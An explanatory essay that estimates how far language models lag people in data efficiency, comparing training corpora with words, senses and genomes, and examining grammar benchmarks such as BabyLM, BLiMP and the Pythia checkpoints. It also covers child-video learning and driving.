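# When could machine learning match human data efficiency?

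## What does it mean for a machine to match human data efficiency?

Data efficiency, also called sample efficiency, is how little training data a learner needs to reach a stated level of performance. People are far more data-efficient than today's language models, the AI systems that learn by predicting text and run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Frank (2023) estimated that the language models GPT-3 and Chinchilla were trained on a thousand to a hundred thousand times as much language as a person takes in over the first twenty years of life.

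A machine would match human data efficiency if it reached a person's level of ability with no more data than the person had. The data gap is the ratio of the machine's data to the person's, and it would have to fall to one. Forecasts of when that will happen use the size of the gap today, how much of it larger models would close, and how much the data requirement falls each year as training methods improve.

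People disagree about what the gap means. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, noted that several leading researchers, including Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, saw the need for so much data as a sign of limits in current techniques. Others still do, but they draw different conclusions. Knoche (2026), in *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, contrasts the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who expects much better algorithms to be found, with the forum writer Yarrow Bouchard, who concludes that human-level AI is not close because nobody knows how to close the gap. Knoche thinks most of the gap is a side effect of how labs train networks: they start them from scratch, keep them small compared with a brain, and feed them more text because text is cheap. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks the gap is real and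 that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether". But Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, also argues that the gap may matter little commercially, since a lab pays for wasteful training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions.

How far we can trust a trend line depends on which of them is right. If something basic is missing, the gap could close suddenly or stay open for decades, and past progress would be little help in predicting which.

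### The basic terms

A language model reads text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, so a 90,000-word novel is roughly 120,000 tokens. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) uses the usual measure, cross-entropy in nats. This is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.69, and one that always gives it a probability of one in twenty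 has a loss of about 3.0.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict a huge body of text, most of it from the web. Post-training is all the training that comes afterwards. Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* describes reinforcement learning, the kind of post-training that became a focus in 2024. The model attempts problems in areas such as maths or coding, and training makes it more likely to produce solutions like the correct ones.

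An epoch is one full pass through the training text. A model that goes through 100 million tokens four times has trained for four epochs and processed 400 million tokens, but it has had only 100 million tokens of data. Repetition therefore substitutes computation for data, but only up to a point. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) found that with ordinary settings, too many epochs make the loss on unseen text rise again, which is called overfitting.

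### The scaling law

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula to the losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other letters on the right are constants that the researchers estimate from the training runs.

E is the irreducible loss. After "she opened the", the next word might be "door" or "letter", and no predictor can always get it right. A/N^α is the penalty for a small model, which shrinks as N grows. B/D^β is the penalty for little data, which shrinks more and more slowly as D grows. For example, if β were 0.3, each doubling of the data would remove about a fifth of the remaining penalty. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) still uses this form, applying it to models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left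 to right.

Because the penalties add, a bigger model can make up for some missing data: its smaller second term offsets a larger third one. Once the second term reaches zero, only more data or a better way of learning from it will lower the loss.

Hoffmann and colleagues wanted the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation, which is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, N, times the number of training tokens, D. They found that D should double whenever N doubles. This rule isn't designed to minimize data, so a model trained this way may use many more tokens than the minimum needed to reach its loss.

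### Reading a data multiplier off two curves

A new method's data multiplier is the amount of data a named baseline needs to reach a given result, divided by the amount the new method needs to reach the same result. If the baseline needs 1 billion tokens to reach a certain loss and method X needs 100 million, method X's multiplier is 10.

In practice, researchers train the baseline on several amounts of text and plot its loss against the number of tokens. They then train the new method on a fixed amount of text and use the baseline's curve to find how many tokens the baseline would need to reach the same loss. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) calls that number the method's effective data points. The multiplier is that number divided by the number of tokens the new method used.

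Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, supply a worked case. They followed the rules of Slowrun, a challenge that allows 100 million tokens of web text and as much computation as anyone cares to spend. Their largest run made 960 passes over the text, divided among five models, and combined the predictions of versions saved along the way. It ended at a loss of 2.987. The baseline is nanochat, a public recipe for training small models, whose curve includes these points:

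| Training tokens | Baseline loss |
|---|---|
| 100 million | 4.732 |
| 200 million | 3.883 |
| 400 million | 3.367 |
| 800 million | 3.126 |
| 1.0 billion | 3.046 |
| 1.2 billion | 3.003 |
| 1.4 billion | 2.967 |

A loss of 2.987 falls between the last two rows, at about 1.29 billion tokens, so the multiplier is 12.9.

That figure depends as much on the baseline as on the method. Mandal and colleagues also trained eight separate models in a more conventional way and averaged them, which already gave a multiplier of 10 over nanochat. Measured against that average, the new method's multiplier is about 1.3. Both numbers are correct, but a reader who sees only the larger one will get a very different idea of the advance. Small differences in loss also become large differences in the multiplier where the baseline's curve is flat. The baseline needs 200 million more tokens to lower its loss by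 0.036 at the bottom of the table, but about 4 million would be enough at the top.

The answer also depends on the test. On question-answering benchmarks, the same 960-pass run scored from 13 on ARC-Easy to 20 on SciQ, both sets of science questions. On PIQA, which tests physical common sense, it scored 14.7, while a shorter run of 256 passes scored 17.0 despite its worse loss. The shorter run's higher score is probably noise, because the standard error on these accuracies is about one percentage point, and at that level of accuracy the baseline needs several hundred million tokens to gain a point.

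Scale is the harder problem because the experiments are tiny. Suppose the baseline and the new method both follow the data part of the scaling law, with the same E and β but different values of B. Setting their losses equal gives a multiplier of (B_baseline/B_new)^(1/β), which is the same for any number of tokens. Kim and colleagues fitted such curves to three recipes, found exponents between 0.23 and 0.24 and similar values of E, and predicted that their gains would persist. They may be right, but they fitted the curves to only four data sizes, the largest 1.6 billion tokens, and Patel estimates that frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. With exponents that differed by 0.01, a ten-thousandfold increase in data would raise a multiplier of 5 to about 7.5 if the new method had the larger exponent, or lower it to about 3.4 if the baseline did.

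We should not expect every method to give a constant multiplier. Tucker and colleagues distinguish improvements that act like multiplying the dataset by a constant factor from those that act like adding a fixed amount of data, as when a model carries over what it learned from another dataset. An improvement equivalent to 100 million extra tokens effectively doubles a dataset of 100 million tokens, but adds only 10% to a dataset of a billion.

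### Compute multipliers

Much of the published evidence on AI progress is about computation rather than data. A new method's compute multiplier is the amount of computation a named baseline needs to reach a given result, divided by the amount the new method needs. In Amodei's example, if a $10 million training run solves 40% of a set of coding tasks, a method with a compute multiplier of 2 reaches the same score for $5 million.

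Compute multipliers also vary with scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes a comparison between the transformer, the design behind current language models, and an older design called the LSTM. The transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold in very small training runs and 26-fold in runs with thirty times the computation. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that some improvements hurt the performance of the smallest models tested and matched the baseline only as the models grew.

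A method can do well on the data multiplier and badly on the compute multiplier, or the reverse. Mandal and colleagues' run made 960 passes over its data, which comes to 96 billion tokens of processing, while nanochat would reach the same loss after processing about 1.3 billion. The run therefore needed 12.9 times less data but around 75 times as much processing, before allowing for differences in model size. In the other direction, training on each token once gives the best loss per unit of computation, according to *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025). But a single pass doesn't get the most out of a limited text. A fall in the computation needed for training therefore can't be assumed to mean a rise in data efficiency.

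### The bare projection

Suppose machines need G times as much data as people, and each year's methods need r times less data than the year before's. After t years the gap is G/r^t. It reaches one when

t = ln G / ln r

If the gap G is 10,000 and the yearly multiplier r is 2, the gap closes in 13.3 years. These numbers only illustrate the arithmetic. With the same gap, it takes 8.4 years if r is 3 and 22.7 years if r is 1.5. When r is 2, a tenfold error in G changes the answer by only 3.3 years. If larger models would supply a factor m of the saving, G/m replaces G.

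The formula is only as good as its assumptions, and it needs four.

Estimating how many years remain requires a single, well-defined gap. Knoche objects that sample efficiency is "poorly defined without a specification of priors", meaning whatever the learner already knows. A pretrained model can often use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading the documentation once, which seems quite human, but the same network could not do this without training. Patel replies that even after pretraining, each new skill takes hundreds of human experts to produce examples. Whoever is right, the gap G and the yearly rate of improvement r must at least refer to the same thing. Dividing a gap in learning to drive by yearly gains in predicting web text would give a meaningless number of years.

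The rate must also hold steady. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) assume this in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, where the "effective data" in a dataset of fixed size grows by a constant percentage each year. If effective data doubles every T years, closing the gap G takes T × log₂(G) years. Ho and colleagues also tried models in which the scaling law's exponents change over time, and some of these predicted the results nearly as well, so their data do not show that the rate is constant. The Epoch AI essay adds that a model in which progress depends only on the date falsely assumes that all labs have equally good methods at any given time.

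The gains from different methods also have to multiply, so that two methods that each halve the data needed together cut it to a quarter. This sometimes works. Kim and colleagues improved data efficiency by a factor of 2.29 with much stronger regularization, a penalty that discourages overfitting. Averaging many models as well added a further factor of 2.26, for a total of 5.17. But one method can also reduce the benefit of another. Mandal and colleagues train each saved version of a model partly to imitate the one before it. This improves the individual versions but makes them more alike, and averaging works best when they differ. Combining the two methods still helped overall, but some of the benefit was lost.

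Finally, the formula holds only if improvement has no ceiling, since the data requirement in it shrinks by the same factor every year indefinitely. Real methods level off. The 5.17 is an estimated limit for infinitely many models of infinite size, and the best set of models that Kim and colleagues trained reached 3.75. More computation would bring that recipe closer to its limit but not past it, so r will stay steady only if researchers keep finding new recipes at a steady pace.

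## How much more data do machines take in than people?

The projection starts from the gap G, which is usually estimated by dividing the number of words in a model's training text by the number a person has heard and read. This gives about 100,000, give or take a factor of ten. Most of the disagreement is over whether words are the right thing to count.

### Words heard and read

In *Mapping the Early Language Environment Using All-Day Recordings and Automated Analysis*, Gilkerson and Richards (2017) collected 3,213 twelve-hour recordings of children aged 2 months to 4 years and analysed them with software. Knoche puts the result at a few million adult words a year, or tens of millions by age 12 if the rate stays the same. BabyLM, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, rounds this to 100 million words by age 13.

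Newer, denser recordings suggest that the round number isn't far off. For *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project* (Raviv, Hasenfratz and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton team put cameras and microphones in the main living areas of 15 homes and recorded 12 to 14 hours a day for a median of 944 days. In *The Richness of Experience*, Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026) transcribed the speech around eight of the children and got between 6 and 27 million words for each. One child, whom they call Coral, was within earshot of about 10 million words a year, which would come to 130 million over thirteen years. The microphones missed whatever Coral heard outside the home, but they also picked up plenty of talk that a baby probably ignored.

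Coral's home was talkative, but the amount of speech children hear varies widely. I-LABS's *What Grows a Child's Language?* describes a study of poorer Spanish-speaking families in which some children heard fewer than 2,000 words a day and others almost 29,000. Over a year, that is about 0.7 million words versus 10.6 million.

For adults we have to extrapolate. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, sets a lower bound of 30 million words by age 20, for someone who hears about 100,000 a month and reads little. His upper bound is 400 million, for someone who hears a million a month and also reads two or three books a week from childhood on. Patel's estimate in *The data black hole at the center of AI* falls between the two. Patel assumes 2,000 words an hour, heard or seen, for a total of 200 million tokens by adulthood. With 16 waking hours a day,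 18 years at that rate is 210 million words, or about 280 million tokens, so Patel seems to have counted words and called them tokens, though this makes little difference here.

None of these totals includes repetition. When Raviv and colleagues trained a small speech model on Coral's recordings, it learned very few words from a single pass. It needed 25 to 30 exposures a day, most of them replays of recent speech, which the researchers liken to the replay of memories during sleep. If replays counted as data, a child's total would be many times larger. But Byrnes points out that a person replaying a memory is mostly not attending to anything new, so replay replaces fresh data rather than adding to it. It seems best to count only new data for people, as for machines.

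### Tokens in the training corpus

Developers of several open models have published the size of their training corpora. Knoche lists 14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3, 15 trillion for Llama 3.1, 36 trillion for Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout, all from 2024 or 2025. Many companies keep their totals secret, so outsiders can only guess at the figures for the newest closed models. Patel guesses tens to hundreds of trillions.

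These corpora have grown quickly. Frank used figures of half a trillion tokens for GPT-3, about a trillion for Chinchilla and a leaked 3.6 trillion for another company's model. Llama 4 Scout's corpus is 80 times the size of GPT-3's, while children hear about as many words as before. The ratio of training text to the words children hear has therefore risen steeply while training methods improved.

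We should be careful with the ratio of machine to human data, because the size of a corpus shows how much text a lab chose to use, not how much its model needed. Small models cost less to run, so labs have good commercial reasons to train them on more text than they otherwise would. A frontier model is also trained on text about law, chemistry and football in dozens of languages, a wider range than any person reads. Published totals leave out the web text that labs discard before training, but may include text generated by other models.

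Still, waste by labs doesn't fully explain the gap. Frank notes that adults pass most of the tests that researchers set for language models after taking in far less language than the models do. Machines also do badly when they are trained on only as much language as a child gets. Toddlers begin to produce sentences after 10 to 30 million words, but training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on 30 million words produces "a nonsense generator", said Frank, as quoted in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026).

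### The ratio and the published estimates

A 13-year-old has taken in a hundred million words, or about 133 million tokens, so 15 to 40 trillion tokens is 113,000 to 300,000 times as many. For an 18-year-old with 280 million tokens, the ratio is 54,000 to 143,000. It is 28,000 to 75,000 for Frank's heavy reader, and 375,000 to a million for his 20-year-old who has heard very little language.

Patel describes the difference as "close to a million fold", the top of his range. If a person takes in 200 million tokens, that ratio requires a training corpus of nearly 200 trillion. Published corpora give ratios of 75,000 to 200,000 for the same human figure.

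Counting only language, Frank estimated a gap of four to five orders of magnitude (factors of ten) for children and at least three for literate adults. He was comparing people with the models of 2020 to 2022, so his adult figure is now out of date. GPT-3's corpus was about 940 times what the heavy reader had taken in, and today's published corpora are 30 to 80 times the size of GPT-3's.

In a 2025 discussion of how OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, the company's researcher Daniel Selsam estimated that language models are about 100,000 times less data-efficient than humans. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* reports the estimate but gives no calculation for it. Dividing 20 trillion tokens by 200 million gives the same number. According to notes by Lockwood, someone else in the discussion expected progress to come from stacking small gains, "10% here, 20% there". Closing a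 100,000-fold gap would take about 63 gains of 20% each.

Flapping Airplanes, a startup trying to build AI that learns from far less text, estimates that humans are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* doesn't explain what the company counted, but the range matches Patel's comparison of 200 million tokens for a person with 20 to 200 trillion for a model. The company had just raised $180 million to work on the problem, so it has no reason to understate the gap. Core Automation, the other startup in the article, aims for models that need 100 times less data, which would reduce a 100,000-fold gap to 1,000-fold.

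The agreement among these estimates is weak evidence that they are accurate, because they all seem to repeat the same division with slightly different corpora. In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) treats any such comparison as accurate only to an order of magnitude, partly because people also learn from what they see, touch and do.

### Counting the senses

In Knoche's example, a child who first hears the word "zebra" has already spent years learning to pick out objects and animals, and only has to attach the new word to something they can already see. A text-only model has to work out what a zebra is from the words that tend to appear near "zebra". If those years of looking helped the child learn the word, they should arguably count toward the total data the child used.

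The best-known estimate of how much visual data a child receives comes from Yann LeCun's slides for a 2024 talk at Harvard. He multiplied 2 million optic nerve fibres by 10 bytes a second and by the 16,000 hours that a child is awake in its first four years, which gives about 1,150 terabytes. A corpus of 10 trillion tokens, stored at 2 bytes each, takes up 20 terabytes. A four-year-old would have received 57 times as much data as a model trained on that corpus, and by age 12 the ratio would be about 170.

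Knoche redid the sum in June 2026 and changed most of the inputs. The largest correction is to the rate per fibre. In 2006 Koch and colleagues measured signals from guinea-pig retinas and estimated that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second through roughly a million fibres. That is about 10 bits a second per fibre, where LeCun had 10 bytes, or 80 bits. Knoche also assumes the second eye adds only 20%, since both eyes see nearly the same scene. The total is 12 million bits a second, which comes to 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits, or 300 terabytes, over the 200 million seconds that a child is awake before age 12.

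For the machine, Knoche counts 40 trillion tokens of text at four characters per token. Because written language is so predictable, Knoche assigns each character only one bit of information, which gives a total of 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. The child's eyes have delivered 15 times as much. The ratio falls to about 4 if we count the text as stored on disk, at 16 bits per token, and rises to 40 if we use a 15-trillion-token corpus at one bit per character. Knoche guesses that the other senses might double the child's total.

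By this count there is no gap left to close, but the count removes much more of the redundancy from text than from vision. Text is counted at one bit per character, which leaves out nearly everything predictable in it. The retina does compress what it sends, but a child who looks at the same kitchen every morning gets much the same signal each time, and all of it is included in the 300 terabytes. Knoche acknowledges that the figure still contains this longer-term redundancy. Nobody has a good estimate of how much would remain without it, and the remainder could easily be a small fraction of the total.

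Patel estimates a far lower total of tens to hundreds of billions of tokens for all the senses, from birth to adulthood. At 100 billion, that is about 260 tokens per waking second. Knoche's 12 million bits per second for vision, at 4 bits per token, is 3 million tokens, more than 10,000 times as many. A reader of Knoche's post gave a still higher figure, an upper bound of 4 × 10¹⁷ bits based on a published rate for all the senses, but warned that most of it would be redundant. If people take in Patel's 100 billion tokens, machines still take in 150 to 400 times as much.

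Patel and Byrnes doubt that the volume of data matters much. People who are blind from birth, and deafblind people, are about as intelligent as anyone else, except at tasks that directly need the missing sense. Byrnes recalls, without having checked, that vision supplies over 99% of the data reaching the brain, and vision and hearing together over 99.5%. If those figures are right, losing 99% of the data makes no obvious difference to general intelligence. A blind 12-year-old would have received at most about 2.4 × 10¹³ bits, less than a sixth of the information in Knoche's text corpus, and a deafblind child half that.

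This is a good argument, but it depends on Byrnes's percentages. If Knoche is right that the other senses together carry about as much as vision, a blind child still receives 15 times as much data as the text corpus holds. Blind children's success makes it hard to believe that terabytes of video are essential, but it doesn't show that a mind could develop just as well from words alone, because blind children also handle objects, move around and talk to people who respond to them. Frank lists both sensory experience and social interaction among the possible reasons why people need so little language.

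Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million language tokens. That would widen the gap, but he gives no count of signed words, which are as much language as spoken ones.

Another problem with the factor of 15 is that it compares everything a child sees with only the text a model reads, even though frontier models also train on images. Byrnes doesn't know how many bytes the images would add, but guesses a lot.

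### Counting evolution

A newborn may also have a head start. Frank notes that some researchers believe infants have innate knowledge of objects, agents and events, while others believe that the brain's built-in constraints lead infants to such knowledge quickly. If either group is right, evolution has done something like pretraining, and it is unfair to compare a child with a model that starts from random numbers.

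People rely on what they already know. Knoche describes a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues had people play a simple platform game, then disguised its objects so that players could no longer recognize them. The time needed to finish rose from under two minutes to over twenty. In a smaller version of the game, most of the disguises made little difference to an artificial agent that learned by exploring, since it had no prior knowledge of things like ladders. But the players were adults who had learned about ladders and keys during their lives, so the experiment can't separate inherited knowledge from learned knowledge.

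The main objection to inherited pretraining is that the genome is too small to hold a trained network. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, or 2 bits, so the genome holds 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. (Patel says 3 gigabytes, which is right only if each base pair is stored as a whole byte.) A brain has about 150 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons. Even if the whole genome described the brain, which it doesn't, each bit would have to set 25,000 synapses. A frontier model with 5 trillion parameters, Patel's rough figure, needs 5 terabytes at one byte per parameter, more than 6,000 times the size of the genome.

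We could also count the genome, which at 4 bits a token would add 1.5 billion tokens to the human total, over five times the language that Patel's 18-year-old has taken in. The gap for that 18-year-old would fall to a factor of between 8,400 and 22,000. Much of the genome has nothing to do with learning, so this count is too generous in that respect. But it is also far too strict, because a short instruction about how to learn could reduce the text a learner needs by much more than the instruction's own length. A language model likewise can't learn from its corpus without training code, which is tiny by comparison.

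We could also count the experience evolution used rather than what it left behind. Knoche describes each organism's life as one trial in a search that ran for hundreds of millions of years. Those lives would add up to an enormous amount of experience, but each provided very little information, mainly whether the animal reproduced. It is hard to see how to convert that into tokens.

A middle view seems more plausible. Patel thinks evolution found good hyperparameters (settings that a programmer fixes before training) and good loss functions (what the brain learns to get better at). The learning itself then happens within a lifetime. Adam Marblestone argued on Patel's podcast that the loss functions were the more important discovery. In people, these would include drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity, which a small genome could plausibly specify.

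Curiosity is the drive with the best evidence. Some Atari games give so few rewards that ordinary trial and error fails. Agent57, a system that earned extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the standard human score on all 57 games in the usual set. Knoche thinks this suggests that drives are part of the explanation, though a high final score isn't evidence of learning from little data. According to Knoche, Byrnes doubts that drives explain much of the gap, and expects most of the answer to be an undiscovered way of learning a model of the world and planning with it. Knoche is sceptical of another possible explanation, the rule by which the brain adjusts its connections. The biologically realistic rules tried so far don't work as well as the standard method for training large networks.

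If the middle view is right, evolution doesn't belong in G, because it supplied a better method. A lab that found an equivalent method would see a jump in r, the yearly improvement. Knoche expects simple drives such as curiosity to be fairly easy to copy, but thinks rediscovering the more finely tuned ones would take a lot of computation.

### The gap under each count

Researchers mostly measure yearly gains in data efficiency in tokens of text, so a projection should use one of the ratios that compare a model's training text with the words a person takes in. These ratios run from 28,000 to a million. If, for illustration, the data requirement halved every year, closing the gap would take about 15 to 20 years. Including sensory data would change the estimate far more than the choice among these ratios, but we would then need a yearly rate for learning from sight and sound as well as text.

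Every row in the table compares a person with a corpus of 15 to 40 trillion tokens. The figures for the genome and the retina are converted from bits at 4 bits per token.

| What counts as the person's data | Person's total, in tokens | Machine's text as a multiple of it |
|---|---|---|
| Words to age 20, with little language at home | 40 million | 375,000 to 1,000,000 |
| Words to age 13 | 133 million | 113,000 to 300,000 |
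| Words to age 18, at 2,000 an hour | 280 million | 54,000 to 143,000 |
| Words to age 20, for a heavy reader | 533 million | 28,000 to 75,000 |
| Words to age 18, plus the whole genome | 1.8 billion | 8,400 to 22,000 |
| All the senses to adulthood, on Patel's estimate | about 100 billion | 150 to 400 |
| Signals from the retina to age 12, on Knoche's estimate | 600 trillion | 0.025 to 0.07 |

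## Does the gap depend on which ability is tested?

The data gap between machines and people differs by factors of thousands across abilities such as grammar and driving, and for some abilities nobody can yet quantify it. Dividing the size of a training corpus by the number of words a person has heard misses this variation because it gives the same ratio for every ability.

### Grammar

Entrants in the BabyLM Challenge, held every year since 2023, train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. The main grammar test is BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Only one sentence in each pair is grammatical, as with "the dogs near the gate are barking" and "the dogs near the gate is barking". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

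Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) report in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* that adults score about 90% on this test individually and 96% when researchers pool their answers. They also cite evidence that children process grammar much as adults do by age five, after hearing about 50 million words. A model that scored 90% after training on 50 million words would therefore roughly match human data efficiency on this test.

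The best entries in the early BabyLM rounds came fairly close to people on grammar. *Bigger is not always better* (Wilcox, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of the best 2023 entries were only a few percentage points below. The 2024 winner was GPT-BERT. GPT models learn to predict the next word, and BERT models learn to fill in missing words anywhere in a sentence (The Transmitter, *The BabyLM Challenge*, 2025). GPT-BERT learns to do both and has the highest BLiMP scores in Bazin and colleagues' review.

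| BLiMP score | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| ELC-BERT, a 2023 winner | 80% | not listed |
| GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner | 81% | 86% |
| Best 2026 scores in the snapshots below | 73% | 81% |

The 73% is the highest score among ten leading entries that *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) copied from the leaderboard in September. The 81% was the best English score by May, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026). *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) introduced a track that also covers Dutch and Chinese. The best scores in those two languages were 82% and 79%, after training on 50 million words.

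Scores fell after 2024 at least partly because the rules changed. The organizers had noticed that more passes over the text improved results, and from 2025 they allowed only about ten (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, 2025). They then retrained GPT-BERT under the new limit, on the competition's standard text. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) reports that one version scores 72% in the smaller track, which is nine points below the 2024 result. The limit on passes may not explain the whole drop, because GPT-BERT's developers had chosen most of its original training text themselves.

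We therefore can't use BabyLM's history to measure how fast data efficiency improves each year. The only comparison under equal limits is discouraging. With 100 million words, the best 2025 challenge entry averaged 58.4 on the language tests, while the retrained GPT-BERT averaged 63.0. With 10 million words, the best entry beat GPT-BERT by one point.

We can still make a rough estimate of the grammar gap. GPT-BERT's score rose by five points between 10 and 100 million words. If another tenfold increase added five more, it would reach 91% at a billion words, which is 20 times what a five-year-old has heard. If the data requirement halved every year, a 20-fold gap would close in a little over four years, compared with nearly 17 for a 100,000-fold gap. Two scores are a weak basis for extrapolation, but the grammar gap looks thousands of times smaller than the ratio between corpora.

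BLiMP may also be too easy to distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. Charpentier and colleagues found that some 2025 entries did about as well on it as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which had trained on trillions of tokens. The Llama model is clearly better at conversation.

### Harder grammar and meaning

The small models do worse on constructions that children rarely hear. Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-2 trained on 10 million words scores 65% on PoSH-Bench, a set of sentence pairs built around such constructions. It is barely above chance at forming questions, and training it on 50 million words doesn't help. But the models don't fail uniformly. In *BabyLM's First Constructions*, Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain found that models from the 2024 round had learned a variety of constructions, including some that look the same on the surface.

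Models have even more trouble with meaning. The entity-tracking test describes objects moving in and out of boxes, and the model must pick the right contents from five options, so guessing scores 20%. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) reports that a GPT-2 model scored 17% after training on 10 million words and 16% after 37 million. The leading entries that Yang and colleagues list scored between 17% and 29%.

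Models learn little about the world even from 100 million words. When *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) appeared, the leaderboard's best model scored 59.5% on a test of elementary facts, where guessing scores 50%. The best model in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) scored 40% on a test of physical common sense, where guessing scores 37.5%.

We can't calculate a data gap from these results because we don't know how many words a model needs to reach the human score, and we can't predict where a curve that is still flat will start to rise. Much larger models do learn to track objects and answer questions about the world, so some number of words is presumably enough. That number could be anywhere from hundreds of millions to trillions.

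### Grammar over a longer training run

We can track grammatical ability much further with the Pythia models, because their developers saved copies throughout training. In July 2026 Saldaña Ulloa published BLiMP scores for these copies, each accurate to about two percentage points.

| Tokens seen | Pythia, 160 million parameters | Pythia, 410 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 134 million | 44.2% | 47.5% |
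| 2.1 billion | 64.7% | 66.0% |
| 8.4 billion | 75.6% | 75.8% |
| 34 billion | 77.2% | 80.6% |
| 300 billion | 74.4% | 80.5% |

Saldaña Ulloa concludes that the models needed three to four orders of magnitude more words than a child hears by age 13. This estimate counts all 300 billion training tokens, which contain 2,300 times as many words as the 100 million a child hears. But the smaller model had almost stopped improving by 8.4 billion tokens, or about 6.5 billion words, which is 65 times the child's total. Neither model reached 90%, so the 65-fold gap is for a mediocre score.

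In the first row, after 134 million tokens, or about 100 million words, both Pythia models still did no better than guessing. BabyLM's basic GPT-2 model scores 75% with the same number of words, but it makes ten passes over them, while Pythia had made only one pass over its text. Pythia also updates its parameters once every 2 million tokens, so it had made only 64 updates by then. The start of a large training run is therefore a poor guide to what a model could learn from a small corpus.

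Other abilities lagged behind grammar here too. The largest Pythia model that Saldaña Ulloa tested, with 1.4 billion parameters, scored 82% on BLiMP but 69% on a test of physical common sense where guessing scores 50%.

### Predicting the next token

Most measurements of data efficiency use loss, which raises a different problem because people are bad at predicting tokens. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, Shlegeris and colleagues (2022) asked people to guess the next token in passages from the web. Their guesses were right about 29% of the time, less often than those of even small language models. In a second experiment, people judged which of two tokens was more likely, and their estimated loss was also worse than that of small models.

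Models passed human loss years ago, so a falling loss curve has no future point at which it will reach the human level. We could still ask how few tokens a model needs to match human loss, and the number might be quite small. But we wouldn't learn much from it, because people don't practise guessing tokens, and what they learn from language shows up in other ways.

Projections based on loss have to use a machine's loss as the target instead. For example, they might estimate when a new method will need only 200 million tokens to reach the same loss as a model trained on 20 trillion. This target is clear, but reaching it would mean matching today's models with a person's amount of data, which is not the same as matching people.

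The target is too demanding in that predicting text from the whole web takes knowledge of thousands of subjects. 200 million tokens can't contain all the facts that a model picks up from 20 trillion, and people don't know those facts either. The target is also too lenient, since a model could reach it and still need far more practice than a person to learn a new job.

### Learning from a child's point of view

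Some researchers have trained models on what a child sees and hears. SAYCam is a collection of video from cameras that three young children wore on their heads. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong and colleagues (2024) used 61 hours of one child's video to train a model to match each image with the words spoken at the time. The model then had to pick which of four pictures went with a word. It was right 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images, scored 67%.

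In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, Orhan and Lake (2024) trained models on 200 hours of one child's video, without any words. On average, their best models did about 70% as well on visual tests as a strong model trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million photographs.

In both cases the machine had much less data than the child. Sixty-one hours is about 1% of the child's waking hours over the period of filming. The basics of naming things may therefore take surprisingly little data, at least in familiar surroundings. The four-way test used images from the same child's video, and the score fell to 35% when Vong and colleagues switched to photographs of objects on plain backgrounds.

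Nobody has shown that images reduce the amount of language a model needs. BabyLM's image-and-text track had one entry in 2025. It scored 26.7 on the vision tests, while the organizers' models scored almost 50. The better of those models scored 55.8 on the language tests, about the same as GPT-2, which was trained only on text and scored 55.4. But captioned photographs are a poor substitute for a child's experience, and Charpentier and colleagues acknowledge that the image data they supplied may have held entrants back.

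### Learning a new skill

Driving is the usual example of fast human learning. A teenager can learn in about 20 hours, according to *The data black hole at the center of AI*. Tesla's customers have driven around 10 billion miles with its self-driving software, and Waymo's cars about 200 million miles on their own. At an average of 30 miles an hour, Tesla's total is about 17 million times the teenager's practice, and Waymo's is about 330,000 times.

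The teenager has already spent 16 years, or about 93,000 waking hours, finding out how objects move and what other people tend to do. Counting those hours lowers Tesla's ratio to about 3,600 and Waymo's to about 70. Patel says the difference is still at least three to four orders of magnitude, which fits Tesla's mileage but not Waymo's. Neither company's mileage is a good measure of its training data, though. The companies may never have trained on most of those miles, and Waymo also trains on billions of simulated ones.

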